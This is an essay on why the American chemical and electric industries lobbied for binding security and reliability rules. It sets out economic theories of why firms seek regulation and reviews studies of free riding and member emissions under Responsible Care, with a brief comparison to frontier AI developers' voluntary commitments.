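# Why the Chemical and Electric Industries Lobbied for Binding Security Rules, and Whether AI Developers Are Doing the Same

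## Two industries that asked to be regulated

Between 1997 and 2006, the main trade bodies of the American electric and chemical industries asked Congress to put legal force behind their own safety and security practices. Each industry already had a voluntary code, a set of practices that it wrote for itself and that companies could ignore without legal penalty. The trade bodies wanted a mandate, a requirement that a public authority sets or approves under law and can enforce. Congress passed an electric reliability law in 2005 and a chemical security law in 2006.

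Companies usually lobby against new obligations, but the chemical and electric industries asked for them. In July 2005, Jack Gerard, president of the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the trade association of the large US chemical makers, wrote in USA Today, "We know it is rare to hear an industry asking for more ..." He said his members were "calling loudly" for a law giving the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) authority over security in their industry (quoted in the workplace safety magazine ISHN, *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps*, 2005). ACC had made the same request to a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives a month earlier. NERC, the body that wrote the operating rules of the North American power grid, had been seeking enforceable rules since the late 1990s.

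ACC's members were already paying for security, and utilities already had to follow NERC's rules, so it is not obvious what either group stood to gain from federal inspectors and penalties. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have also published voluntary commitments and asked for legislation, so the same question applies to them.

The main dates are these:

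- **1968:** Regional groups of utilities found NERC.
- **1988:** The chemical makers' association starts Responsible Care, its safety and environmental programme.
- **2002:** ACC's board adds a Security Code to Responsible Care.
- **2005:** Congress adds Section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which makes electric reliability standards enforceable.
- **2006:** Congress gives DHS power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants. The department uses it to create the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS).
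- **2023:** Congress lets the authority for CFATS lapse.

### The voluntary codes

The electric code was older than the chemical one. *Testimony of John S. Moot* (Moot, 2006) describes its history to the Senate. Moot was general counsel of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees interstate power transmission. Regional reliability councils covering the 48 contiguous states, several Canadian provinces and part of Baja California founded NERC as a voluntary, industry-sponsored organisation. NERC built up operating policies over several decades, approved planning standards in 1997, and recast both as ninety voluntary standards that took effect in April 2005. The standards applied to the companies that ran the high-voltage grid, but a company that broke one faced no statutory fine. FERC came closest to creating a sanction after the blackout of August 2003, when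 it announced that if a utility's transmission tariff required "good utility practice", it would interpret this to include compliance with NERC's standards. FERC's staff reviewed the standards in 2006 and called them a solid foundation, but found ambiguities and said some standards lacked the objective measures needed for consistent enforcement.

Jennifer Nash studied the codes that trade associations impose on their members. She found them in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy, and she attributed the chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, to the public's poor opinion of chemical makers. According to Quality Digest, outside verification was optional for nearly fifteen years, and members later argued fiercely over whether to require third-party certification. The share of Responsible Care that went beyond what regulation required fell from 87 percent in 1988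 to 25 percent in 2002. Security was an area where a new code could still require more than the law did.

ACC's board began work on the Security Code in January 2002 and adopted it that June. Turner (2005), DuPont's director of global operations security, told the Senate in *Chemical Facility Security* that she had co-led the drafting team, so the companies that would have to follow the Code also wrote it. Marty Durbin, who ran security matters for ACC, described the Code's steps at the House hearing. A member company sorted its sites into four tiers of risk and used approved methods to assess their vulnerabilities. It then installed protections in proportion to the risk and had outsiders, such as the local police or fire service, confirm that the physical measures existed. The Code also covered transport and computer systems.

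These steps were compulsory for all 132 ACC members and for the carriers and warehouses that had signed up as partners. Durbin reported that all 2,040 member facilities had finished their assessments by June 2005 and that nearly all had passed the outside check. In his prepared statement, he named no penalty for companies that fell short. The Code applied only to companies linked to the association, so a firm that resigned or had never joined had no obligations under it. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security specialist at George Washington University who testified alongside Durbin, said the Code lacked fixed metrics and standards for quality control. Representative Edward Markey compared the arrangement to a take-home exam that the industry had graded itself.

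### Two meanings of "security"

Power engineers and chemical lobbyists used the word "security" for different things, which are easy to confuse. Engineers traditionally split the reliability of a grid into adequacy and security. Adequacy meant having enough generation and transmission to meet customers' demand at all times. Security meant the system's ability to withstand a sudden disturbance, such as a short circuit or the unexpected loss of a power station, whether the cause was an attacker or a falling tree. NERC now calls this ability "operating reliability", and its current definition, which PS-Wiki's *Operating Reliability* (2025) reproduces, keeps much of the old wording. At the chemical hearings, security meant protection against deliberate attack, above all by terrorists.

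Electric reliability law covers cyberattacks because of how Congress defined reliable operation. Section 215, as it stands in the U.S. Code, defines it as running the grid within its limits so that cascading failures do not follow from "a sudden disturbance, including a cybersecurity incident". It defines a cybersecurity incident as a malicious act or suspicious event that disrupts, or is an attempt to disrupt, the computers and networks on which the grid depends. These definitions brought standards against cyberattacks within the authority that Congress was creating to prevent blackouts. Congress left adequacy out of that authority, and the same section bars NERC and FERC from ordering anyone to build new power stations or lines.

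According to a FERC statement on the later rule, NERC had already approved the electric industry's first comprehensive cybersecurity standard in August 2003, a voluntary one under which companies certified their own compliance. In August 2006 NERC submitted eight replacements, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, for federal approval. FERC approved them in January 2008, according to a later filing by the ISO/RTO Council (2011), a group of regional grid operators. The standards now cover physical as well as computer security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*.

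This history limits the comparison between the industries. Chemical makers asked for a law to address attacks, while the electric industry asked for one to address blackouts. The electric law also included binding rules against attack, but the industry may have wanted the law for other reasons.

### Four possible motives

When only some companies in an industry pay for precautions, the others are free riding if they enjoy the benefit, such as public confidence in the industry, without paying their share. A company that pays may then want a law that *levels costs* by making every competitor bear a cost that some already bear voluntarily. Durbin told the House that ACC's members had spent more than $2 billion on security since September 2001 and deserved "a level playing field". A related but harsher motive is raising rivals' costs, which means backing a rule because it burdens competitors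 more than oneself. The two motives can lead to identical testimony, but they differ in whether the rule reduces a cost gap between competitors or creates one.

Another motive is to override state laws, which is called preemption. A federal rule that preempts as a ceiling bars states from going further, while a floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter state rules in place. Defensive preemption means seeking a federal rule to escape state rules that are stricter or differ from one another. Maryland and New York had already passed chemical security laws by 2005. ACC had supported both, but Durbin warned against a "patchwork of potentially conflicting state efforts". ISHN noted that the industry had done something similar more than twenty years earlier, when it backed a federal standard on informing workers about chemical hazards, preferring it to a growing number of state right-to-know laws.

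A company may also want *liability cover*, which is legal protection from lawsuits or damages if it follows the rules. After a successful attack on a chemical plant, victims could sue the company for guarding it badly. Cilluffo proposed that the government indemnify companies that met an agreed standard against losses they could not prevent. He also pointed to the SAFETY Act, a federal law that shields sellers and buyers of approved anti-terrorism products from lawsuits. The American Chemistry Council's code later gained recognition under that act, according to the council's *Responsible Care Security Code*.

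The remaining motive is *shaping the rules*. A company that expects regulation anyway does better to help write it than to wait for someone else's version. ACC wanted to avoid a version that let officials require inherently safer technology, which reduces danger by changing the chemicals or the process instead of guarding them. Industry has the most influence through a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. NERC became one under Section 215. This influence can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, but a firm can want a say in the rules without wanting capture.

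A company with any of these motives may also sincerely want safer plants or a steadier grid. A utility on an interconnected network can lose power because of a neighbour's mistake, so its private interest is close to the public's. Distinguishing the four motives is useful because each would lead a company to make different demands.

### Evidence about motive

A lobby's stated reasons are the easiest evidence of its motives to collect, but also the weakest. Spokesmen choose arguments that legislators will like, and a company can call for "a level playing field" whether it wants rivals to match its spending or hopes the expense will put them out of business. The absence of a reason from testimony is equally weak evidence. Durbin's prepared statement did not ask for liability protection, but Cilluffo, testifying alongside him, said any chief executive would want reduced legal liability.

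At the same hearing, Stephen Bandy of Marathon Ashland Petroleum, speaking for the oil refiners and petrochemical makers, said, like Durbin, that his industry had assessed its plants and strengthened them after September 2001 without waiting for the government. But he urged Congress to leave the system alone, because new legislation could disrupt the exchange of information between companies and agencies. Since both lobbies described similar voluntary improvements and only ACC wanted a law, those improvements cannot by themselves explain ACC's position.

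The clauses a group seeks or resists are better evidence of what it wants, because a lobby that holds out for a particular term may lose the whole bill. ACC's list of terms, as ISHN summarised it, included enforcement powers for DHS, as one would expect from companies worried about free riders. It also included credit for the money members had already spent under the Security Code, and assessment methods like those the Code accepted. Those terms would have kept the new cost to members low while outsiders paid in full, although Durbin insisted that ACC wanted recognition from DHS and no exemption from the law. ACC also said that a law requiring companies to write down their weaknesses and then letting the public see them would be worse than the status quo. When a Senate bill finally appeared in December 2005, Gerard complained of "extraneous environmental provisions", according to Bulk Transporter's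 *ACC president chides Congress for security planning* (2005).

Enacted text is harder to interpret because it records a bargain, not one side's wishes. Section 215 requires all users, owners and operators of the bulk grid to comply, which is consistent with a wish to level costs across the industry. It also directs FERC to give "due weight" to the technical expertise of the standard-writing body, and lets FERC reject a standard or order a new one but not draft it, which is consistent with a wish to shape the rules. States keep their authority over reliability as long as their actions do not conflict with a federal standard, and New York may set stricter rules. The section does not shield compliant utilities from lawsuits. A utility lobby intent on preemption or liability protection would have been disappointed, though only the drafts and testimony can show whether anyone asked for more.

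A law covering every facility with large quantities of hazardous material would have fallen mostly on companies outside ACC, but at least some of these did not compete with its members. ACC's members made nearly 90 percent of America's basic industrial chemicals, yet federal auditors found that they owned only about 1,000, or 7 percent, of such facilities. (Durbin's larger figure of 2,040 counted every member site.) Allen Summers testified for the fertilizer trade, whose typical retail site had five to seven employees in a small rural community. Making a dealer of that kind buy a fence would not help ACC's members compete, because he is not a rival to a chemical manufacturer. The gap that worried DHS was also smaller than the 7 percent figure suggests: Assistant Secretary Robert Stephan estimated that about 20 percent of the high-risk part of the industry lay outside both the Code and the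 Coast Guard's port security rules. The argument that ACC's members wanted to level costs with competitors therefore holds only for whatever share of that 20 percent made the same products as they did.

An industry's conduct after a rule takes effect can help show whether it meant what it said beforehand. A lobby that had asked for a law only to quiet its critics would have little reason to defend it once the pressure eased. By March 2010, ACC was asking Congress for long-term regulation of plant security and put its members' security spending over the decade at more than $8 billion, according to Chemical Online's *Industry Asks For Long-Term Regulation Of Chemical Plant Security* (2010). This suggests that ACC's earlier support was sincere, or at least that its position was consistent. But a company that has already paid to comply has a new reason to keep the rule binding on everyone else,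 whatever it wanted in 2005.

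## Economic theories of why a firm would ask for regulation, 1965 to 2008

Inferring a lobby's motive from its conduct requires knowing what a firm with that motive would do. Economists and legal scholars have worked on this since the 1960s, and their answers differ mainly on how the firm gains from regulation. Regulation may make neighbours take precautions, raise competitors' costs, raise the prices customers pay, or override state rules.

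### Free riding under a voluntary code

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains how groups can fail to act on a shared interest because, when the benefit reaches everyone, each member can free ride on the others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) describes the pessimism about industry codes that followed from Olson's work. On this view, if joining is voluntary and no central authority enforces the terms, every firm has an incentive to defect, so codes should never arise. Olson allowed that a group might still succeed if it was small, could coerce its members, or could offer them something outsiders could not get.

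Voluntary codes do arise, and a small example shows how one can benefit its members and still leave them wanting a law. Suppose ten identical firms make a hazardous product and precautions cost each firm 4. Each firm without precautions imposes an expected loss of 1 on each of the ten, itself included, because an accident at its plant would hurt the whole industry. If no firm takes precautions, each bears an expected loss of 10. A firm that takes precautions alone spends 4 and spares the industry a loss of 10, but only 1 of that is its own, so its total burden rises from 10 to 13. No firm therefore acts alone, although all ten would be better off if every firm took precautions.

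If seven firms join a code, three unprotected firms remain, so every firm loses 3, and the seven members also pay 4 for their precautions.

| Situation | Each code member bears | Each outsider bears | All ten bear together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | no members | 10 | 100 |
| Seven firms join a code | 7 | 3 | 58 |
| A mandate binds all ten | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The code reduces each member's burden from 10 to 7, but it helps the outsiders more. A member that resigned would avoid the cost of precautions and bear only the loss of 4 from four unprotected firms. Members will therefore stay only if leaving costs them at least 3 in some other way, such as lost standing with customers or the trade association. Under a mandate all ten firms bear 4, so each member gains 3 and each outsider loses 1.

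The number of firms that have joined the code affects who wants the law. A member's gain from a mandate equals the number of firms still outside the code, so members have little reason to lobby once nearly every firm has joined. Outsiders object only if the code has enough members to make free-riding worthwhile. If only five firms had joined, each outsider would lose 5 without the law but only 4 under it.

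Members spend 4 on their own plants throughout the example, and prices play no part in it. They gain from the law only because outsiders' precautions remove a danger to everyone. If an accident at an outsider's plant harmed only the outsider, members would bear 4 with or without a law. The gain also depends on the law costing no more to comply with than the code. If inspections and paperwork raised the cost of compliance from 4 to 7, members would be as badly off under the law as under the code. And if firms differed in size or danger, a law that covered the harmless ones would add to the industry's costs without protecting anyone.

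Firms can benefit from a regulation without having lobbied for it. If a lobbying campaign costs 14 and the regulation is worth 3 to each firm, no firm would pay for the campaign alone, but seven firms splitting the cost would pay 2 each, for a net gain of 1 each. A trade association that already collects dues can split the cost among its members, so one would expect requests for regulation to come more from associations than from single companies.

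Companies that want regulation to stop free riding should ask for something that companies with other motives would not. The seven members together gain 21 from the mandate and the three outsiders lose 3, so the members could pay for the outsiders' precautions and still profit. Companies worried about free riders should therefore be willing to accept subsidies or cheaper methods for small firms, as long as the danger is removed, but they should insist on wide coverage and real penalties.

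### A shared reputation

The free-riding example assumes that one firm's carelessness harms its competitors. Barnett and King tried to explain why this would happen in an industry whose firms don't share a physical resource such as a fishery or forest. They argued that the firms share a reputation, a kind of intangible commons, because the public, regulators and insurers cannot easily tell a careful plant from a careless one and so judge them all alike. As evidence, they cited research on share prices. After one drug maker recalled a product, a portfolio of fifty rival companies fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. The founding chairman of the nuclear industry's own safety body drew the same conclusion from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

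Governments can also punish an industry as a group. Barnett and King gave the example of Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Officials could not work out which companies had contributed to the dumps, so the government charged all chemical producers a fee. In such a case, a careful company pays for careless ones even if its own customers never doubted it.

A crisis should make this dependence stronger. Barnett and King expected that after a disaster, observers would treat even a minor accident as a sign of what might happen at any similar plant. They found this pattern in chemical companies' share prices. An accident at one firm hurt other firms more after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, and less once the industry had created Responsible Care. They made a similar point about airlines. After September 2001, small security breaches that nobody would have noticed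 before led to public calls for costlier precautions at every carrier. On this account, demand for a law should follow a shock, even if another company suffered it.

Barnett and King explained why firms create a voluntary code. Whether those firms would then ask for a law depends on how the code works. If it reassures the public about the whole industry, through better performance, joint lobbying or joint publicity, a careless firm outside the code remains a threat, and members have reason to want a law that covers it. If the code instead works as a quality mark, showing customers and neighbours that members are safer than non-members, a law that made everyone comply would destroy the distinction members had paid for. A quality mark also needs a credible auditor and must be too expensive for poor performers to be worth earning. Responsible Care, whose outside verification was long optional,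 was badly suited to that role. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which used ten years of data on chemical companies, also favoured the view that firms took part to sustain a benefit to the whole industry, not to earn a reward reserved for members.

Companies that share a reputation can be harmed by incidents at firms they don't compete with. A small-town fertilizer dealer doesn't compete with chemical manufacturers, but if thieves stole his stock and made a bomb, the public might blame "the chemical industry", and the manufacturers would suffer too. Companies protecting a reputation should therefore want the law to cover every business the public would confuse with them, including those that sell different products.

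### Regulation that an industry acquires

Olson's problem affects customers as well as producers, and George Stigler built a theory of regulation on a similar imbalance. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler had reason to doubt this, because his 1962 study of electric utilities with Claire Friedland had found no evidence that regulation lowered the price consumers paid (ProMarket, 2022). In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he proposed that regulation is acquired by an industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

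Stigler analysed regulation in terms of supply and demand. Industries and occupations demand it because the state has resources and powers that can raise their incomes. The political process supplies it, and a relatively small group can prevail in that process. Suppose a rule transfers $40 million a year from 20 million households to one manufacturer. Each household loses $2, too little to justify writing to Congress, while the manufacturer can afford several lobbyists. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) adds that demand for a rule can also be public-spirited, so industry is one possible source of demand among others.

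Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate it with him. Capture suggests an agency that begins independent and later gives way to the companies it oversees. If an industry instead acquires its regulation, the advantage should be visible in the law it asked for, as a barrier to new competitors, protection for its prices, or a say over the rules.

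Stigler's theory is harder to refute than Olson's, because any industry that supports a law presumably expects some benefit from it. It is more useful to ask who loses from a particular clause. NERC's role in writing the standards is the kind of influence that Stigler would have expected the electric industry to seek, but FERC has a veto, and the law also protects customers by preventing blackouts. A clause supports Stigler's theory if it helps the industry and does nothing for safety or reliability, or if the industry keeps it even though it weakens the rule.

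### Raising rivals' costs

An industry may benefit as a group while some of its firms lose. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed how a company can profit by making business more expensive for its competitors. The paper is about antitrust law, and most of its examples concern boycotts, exclusive dealing and wage contracts, but it notes that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it. Unlike undercutting competitors on price, this method can be profitable without the firm first losing money or rivals closing. A rule is also hard to reverse once in place, which makes the threat to rivals credible.

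They imagined an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Each small firm produces until the cost of making one more unit, its marginal cost, equals the market price. The dominant firm serves whatever demand is left. When a rule raises the small firms' marginal costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can sell its original output at a higher price. It profits if this rise in price exceeds the rise in its own average cost. From their equations, with the dominant firm's output held constant, one can work out the size of the price rise:

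price rise = (rise in the fringe's marginal cost) × (1 − σ)s / [(1 − σ)s + d]

In the formula, σ is the dominant firm's market share, s measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and d measures how strongly customers' purchases respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, s is 1 and d is 0.5, the price rises by half the increase in the small firms' marginal cost. The dominant firm then profits from the rule as long as its own average cost rises by less than the price does. If customers buy the same amount at any price, d is zero and the price rises by the full increase in marginal cost. If any price rise would drive all customers away, perhaps because importers sell at a fixed world price, the price cannot rise and the strategy fails.

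Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with variable costs, which rise with each unit produced. Much of the cost of a security rule is fixed, because a company needs a security officer, an assessment and a control room whether it sells much or little. Suppose a rule costs every company $4 million a year. That is $0.04 a unit for a company selling 100 million units and $0.40 a unit for one selling 10 million. If the price rises by $0.40, the large company takes in another $40 million, pays $4 million for compliance and gains $36 million.

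The small company in this example takes in another $4 million and spends it all on compliance, so its profit is unchanged. Customers lose, as do any small companies that closed before the price rose. Salop and Scheffman also found that small companies' profits could rise or fall, because the higher price offsets at least some of the higher cost.

The $36 million gain depends on a higher price. A fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more unit, so a company that stays open has no immediate reason to produce less. The price rises only if small companies close, or decide not to enter, until those that remain can cover the extra $0.40 per unit. This requires that the market still need some small companies' output and that those companies were barely breaking even beforehand. If they had comfortable profits, they could absorb the expense, the price would not change, and the large company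 would lose $4 million. It needs a price rise of at least $0.04 to avoid a loss.

The example also assumes that customers keep buying the same amount. If the large company earned $1 a unit before the rule and sold 10 percent less after it, it would earn $1.40 on each of 90 million units, pay $4 million and finish with $122 million, up from $100 million. The example also assumes that the rule charges each company once. If it charged for each plant instead, and the large company made its 100 million units at ten plants, the company would pay $40 million, or $0.40 a unit like everyone else, and gain nothing from the higher price. This matters for chemical security because ACC's Code applied site by site, so large companies with many dangerous plants paid more than small companies did.

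Pashigian, in *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation*, found that environmental rules reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with serious clean-up problems. This is consistent with compliance being a heavier burden on small plants, but it does not show whether large companies supported the rules for that reason.

A rule can also raise profits without favouring large firms over small ones. Salop and Scheffman credited Maloney and McCormick's *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) with treating cases in which firms seek costly regulation for their rivals and possibly even for themselves. A pollution limit may restrict output across an industry much as a cartel would. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the cost of the last units each plant makes but only $0.50 to its average cost. If customers keep buying nearly as much,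 the price rises by close to $2 and every established firm gains about $1.50 a unit. The gain lasts only while something keeps new producers out. Firms with this motive should therefore want strict limits on new plants and mild ones on existing plants, while a firm trying to burden its present rivals would want existing small plants covered as well.

Salop and Scheffman measured welfare as customers' gains plus companies' profits, which omits harm to people living next to a chemical plant. A security rule might raise prices, injure small competitors and enrich large ones, and still be worth having if it prevented enough deaths. Showing that a company would profit from a rule therefore does not settle whether Congress should pass it.

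### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where his job was to review regulations proposed by other agencies. He expected to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls discovering that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. Some were afraid that he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

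Yandle named his "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a public reason for the laws, so the bootleggers could benefit without having to justify themselves. Yandle also argued that the officials who enforce rules prefer simple, uniform requirements, which are easy to monitor and leave few decisions to get wrong. His example was petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions at every stack by the same percentage, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less.

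Uniform rules can also favour producers who already meet them. Yandle's oldest example is London's weavers, who obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match the London dimensions. ACC's request about assessment methods was similar, since it would have made its members' existing practice the legal standard. But a company that only wanted to avoid paying twice for the same work would have asked for the same thing.

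Yandle's theory later became more ambitious. The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* presents it as the claim that a regulation needs both groups' support to emerge and endure. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his original theory "perhaps novel but crude". He has since applied the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to artificial intelligence, according to his author page at Reason.

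The theory's weakness is that almost any regulation has someone who profits from it and someone else who supports it on principle, so finding one of each establishes little. Stronger evidence is that both groups support the same clause, and that the clause helps the company more than the public purpose requires. A Sunday closing law passes this test because it removes the bootleggers' competition whether or not it reduces drinking. Such a coalition can fail to form when people who all want a security law disagree about its central requirement, as they did when the chemical industry resisted inherently safer technology.

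### Escaping the states

A company might also support one regulation to avoid another. In 1985 E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that inconsistent state laws could lead an industry to lobby for a uniform federal one. Their main cases were car makers and producers of soft coal, who faced the threat of differing and increasingly strict state rules on air pollution. Elliott and his colleagues attributed the first significant federal air pollution laws partly to these industries' efforts to replace the state rules with a single standard.

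DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, named this account defensive preemption theory and applied it to climate change. States were limiting greenhouse gases while Congress did nothing. Industry asked Congress for a single preemptive standard, and environmentalists also sought federal action because they found the state measures inadequate. DeShazo and Freeman thought this combined demand made a federal law more likely.

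When a company asks for a federal rule depends on how many states have passed their own. Suppose that each differing state rule costs the company 3 and a single federal rule would cost it 8. With two states regulating, the company pays 6 and has no reason to want a federal rule. When a third state acts, the cost rises to 9 and the company starts asking for one. It wants the federal rule to be a ceiling, which would stop states from imposing stricter rules. Under a federal floor, states could still do so, and the company might pay the 8 and much of the 9. A company that asks for a federal rule and accepts a floor therefore probably has a motive other than avoiding the cost of differing state rules.

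In 2007, DeShazo and Freeman expected that American climate legislation would soon include a system of tradable emission permits. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argued that Congress had failed to act because most states relied on coal and gas for electricity and would have lost from a federal limit on carbon dioxide. State laws may give an industry a reason to ask for a federal law, but they do not ensure that Congress has the votes to pass one.

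Johnston also disputed the explanation of the earlier air pollution laws. He argued that heavily developed states were already reducing their pollution by 1970, and that their industries and workers wanted federal minimum standards to stop cleaner, less developed states from attracting factories. In this account, these industries and workers would gain by burdening competitors, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory, but the competitors were whole regions instead of firms. The two accounts imply that industry wanted different provisions. Companies trying to escape strict state rules need a federal ceiling on those rules, while companies based in strict states can gain from a federal minimum that binds their competitors and leaves their own state's rules alone. ACC's complaint about a patchwork of state laws fits the account of Elliott and his colleagues, but its earlier support for two of those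 laws does not.

### What each theory implies

None of these theories deals specifically with protection from liability. Such protection fits Stigler's theory best, since the state can grant it to companies at the expense of possible victims, but a company worried about free riders or its reputation would accept it too. A company can also have several of these motives at once, and most of them are consistent with a request for broad coverage or tough penalties. The theories differ on who would support a rule, what its narrower clauses would be, and which facts would make each motive implausible.

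| Theory | Who should support the rule | Which clauses they should seek | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Firms already paying for precautions, against the opposition of those that are not | Coverage of every firm that endangers others; penalties; credit for precautions already taken; help for small firms if it brings them in | The code already includes nearly every dangerous firm, or supporters agree to exempt dangerous outsiders |
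| Shared reputation | Firms that the public judges together, especially after a disaster | Coverage of anyone whose accident the public would blame on the industry, including firms that do not compete with members | Customers and officials can already tell careful firms from careless ones, or members mainly want a mark that sets them apart |
| Regulation acquired by the industry | Established firms as a group | Limits on new competitors; protected prices; control over the rules; liability cover | The industry accepts independent oversight and gains nothing at the expense of customers, new firms or victims |
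| Raising rivals' costs | Large firms, or those that can comply cheaply | Requirements that cost each company the same whatever its size; no exemptions or subsidies for small firms | Supporters back relief for small competitors, the covered firms sell different products, or the price cannot rise |
| Costs imposed on a whole industry | Established firms, large and small | Limits on output; stricter rules for new plants than for old ones | New producers can enter easily, or customers buy much less when the price rises |
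| Bootleggers and Baptists | Firms that profit, together with campaigners who want the rule on principle | Simple, uniform requirements that suit both groups and go beyond the public purpose | The firms and the campaigners want incompatible clauses, or the firms do not resist repeal |
| Defensive preemption | Firms operating in several states, as state rules multiply | A federal ceiling that displaces state law | Firms accept a floor, or ask for the law when no state is threatening to act |

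## What studies of Responsible Care found about free riding, 1988 to 2001

A firm can free ride by staying outside the code or by joining and doing little of the work, so a trade association's membership list is a poor guide to how many firms take precautions. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard when members slacken after joining. In the earlier example of ten firms, if two of the seven members took no precautions, each careful member would bear 9 instead of 7 and would gain 5 from a mandate instead of 3. Careful members might therefore want a law to discipline their fellow members as well as the outsiders.

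Responsible Care made it easy for members to slacken. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes that listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company could satisfy the pollution prevention code by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for this. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were partly responsible, because they often restrict the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. Those rules do not stop a government regulator from fining a company.

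### Which firms joined

King and Lenox matched the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals, to employment records for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They treated 1990 as the first year of Responsible Care because members ratified it in October 1989. Only 130 of the firms belonged in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

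To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They then looked at which firms had joined Responsible Care by 1990. Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to be members. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised it or its brands. These three kinds of firm had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so the pattern fits the theory that firms in an industry share a reputation.

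Members also polluted more than expected for their size and branch, and tended to work in dirtier branches. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although King and Lenox acknowledged that members might only look dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, distinguished free riders, who stay outside a programme, from "laggards", who join without meeting its requirements. He wrote that in Responsible Care the free riders were mostly small firms or firms that made few chemicals, and the laggards were mostly heavy polluters in heavily polluting branches of the industry. He suggested that the laggards joined because a company sued over pollution could cite its membership as evidence that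 it had not been negligent. He drew on this work and a comparison of four trade associations' programmes, made with Jennifer Nash, to argue that programmes without explicit penalties are prone to adverse selection and moral hazard.

### Members' emissions

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied, but members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996, relative to other plants of the same size and type. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation a year, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm, and more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster than others.

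The gap between members and non-members was clearer when King and Lenox compared the years before and after 1990. After the programme began, the average non-member's annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and the average member's by about 2, and the difference remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have directed critics' attention towards firms that had not joined. If so, many non-members were improving under pressure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were free riding on members' efforts.

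Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because firms chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if companies that found pollution hard to cut joined in the hope of learning from others, and better than it was if companies that already planned to cut pollution joined for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on the outcome under study. They can therefore help separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining.

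Their main instruments relied on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while pollution varies from plant to plant. In their hypothetical example, pressure from regulators or local politicians over a New Jersey plant might persuade Dow Chemical to join. Dow's Louisiana plant would then be in the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey would not itself have changed how much that plant polluted. They also used the fact that some firms had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

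Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all plants fell by an average of 4 percent a year, so the gap equalled about four years of average reductions.

That figure is less certain than it looks. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated an increase of about 5 percent in air pollution per employee, which was not statistically different from zero. Without instruments the estimate was about 24 percent, so most of the apparent gap came from which firms joined. The instruments also required that cleaning up one plant did not make it much cheaper to clean up another owned by the same company, which is a strong assumption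 because those plants may share engineers and technology. Statistical tests did not reject the instruments, but the two economists noted that no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

Their earlier version also criticised King and Lenox's data. King and Lenox had estimated changes in plant size partly from a production ratio that plants report to the government, but plants reported it inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Still, neither team found that the average member reduced its pollution more than it would have outside the programme, though the evidence that membership made pollution worse is weaker.

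### Members' accidents

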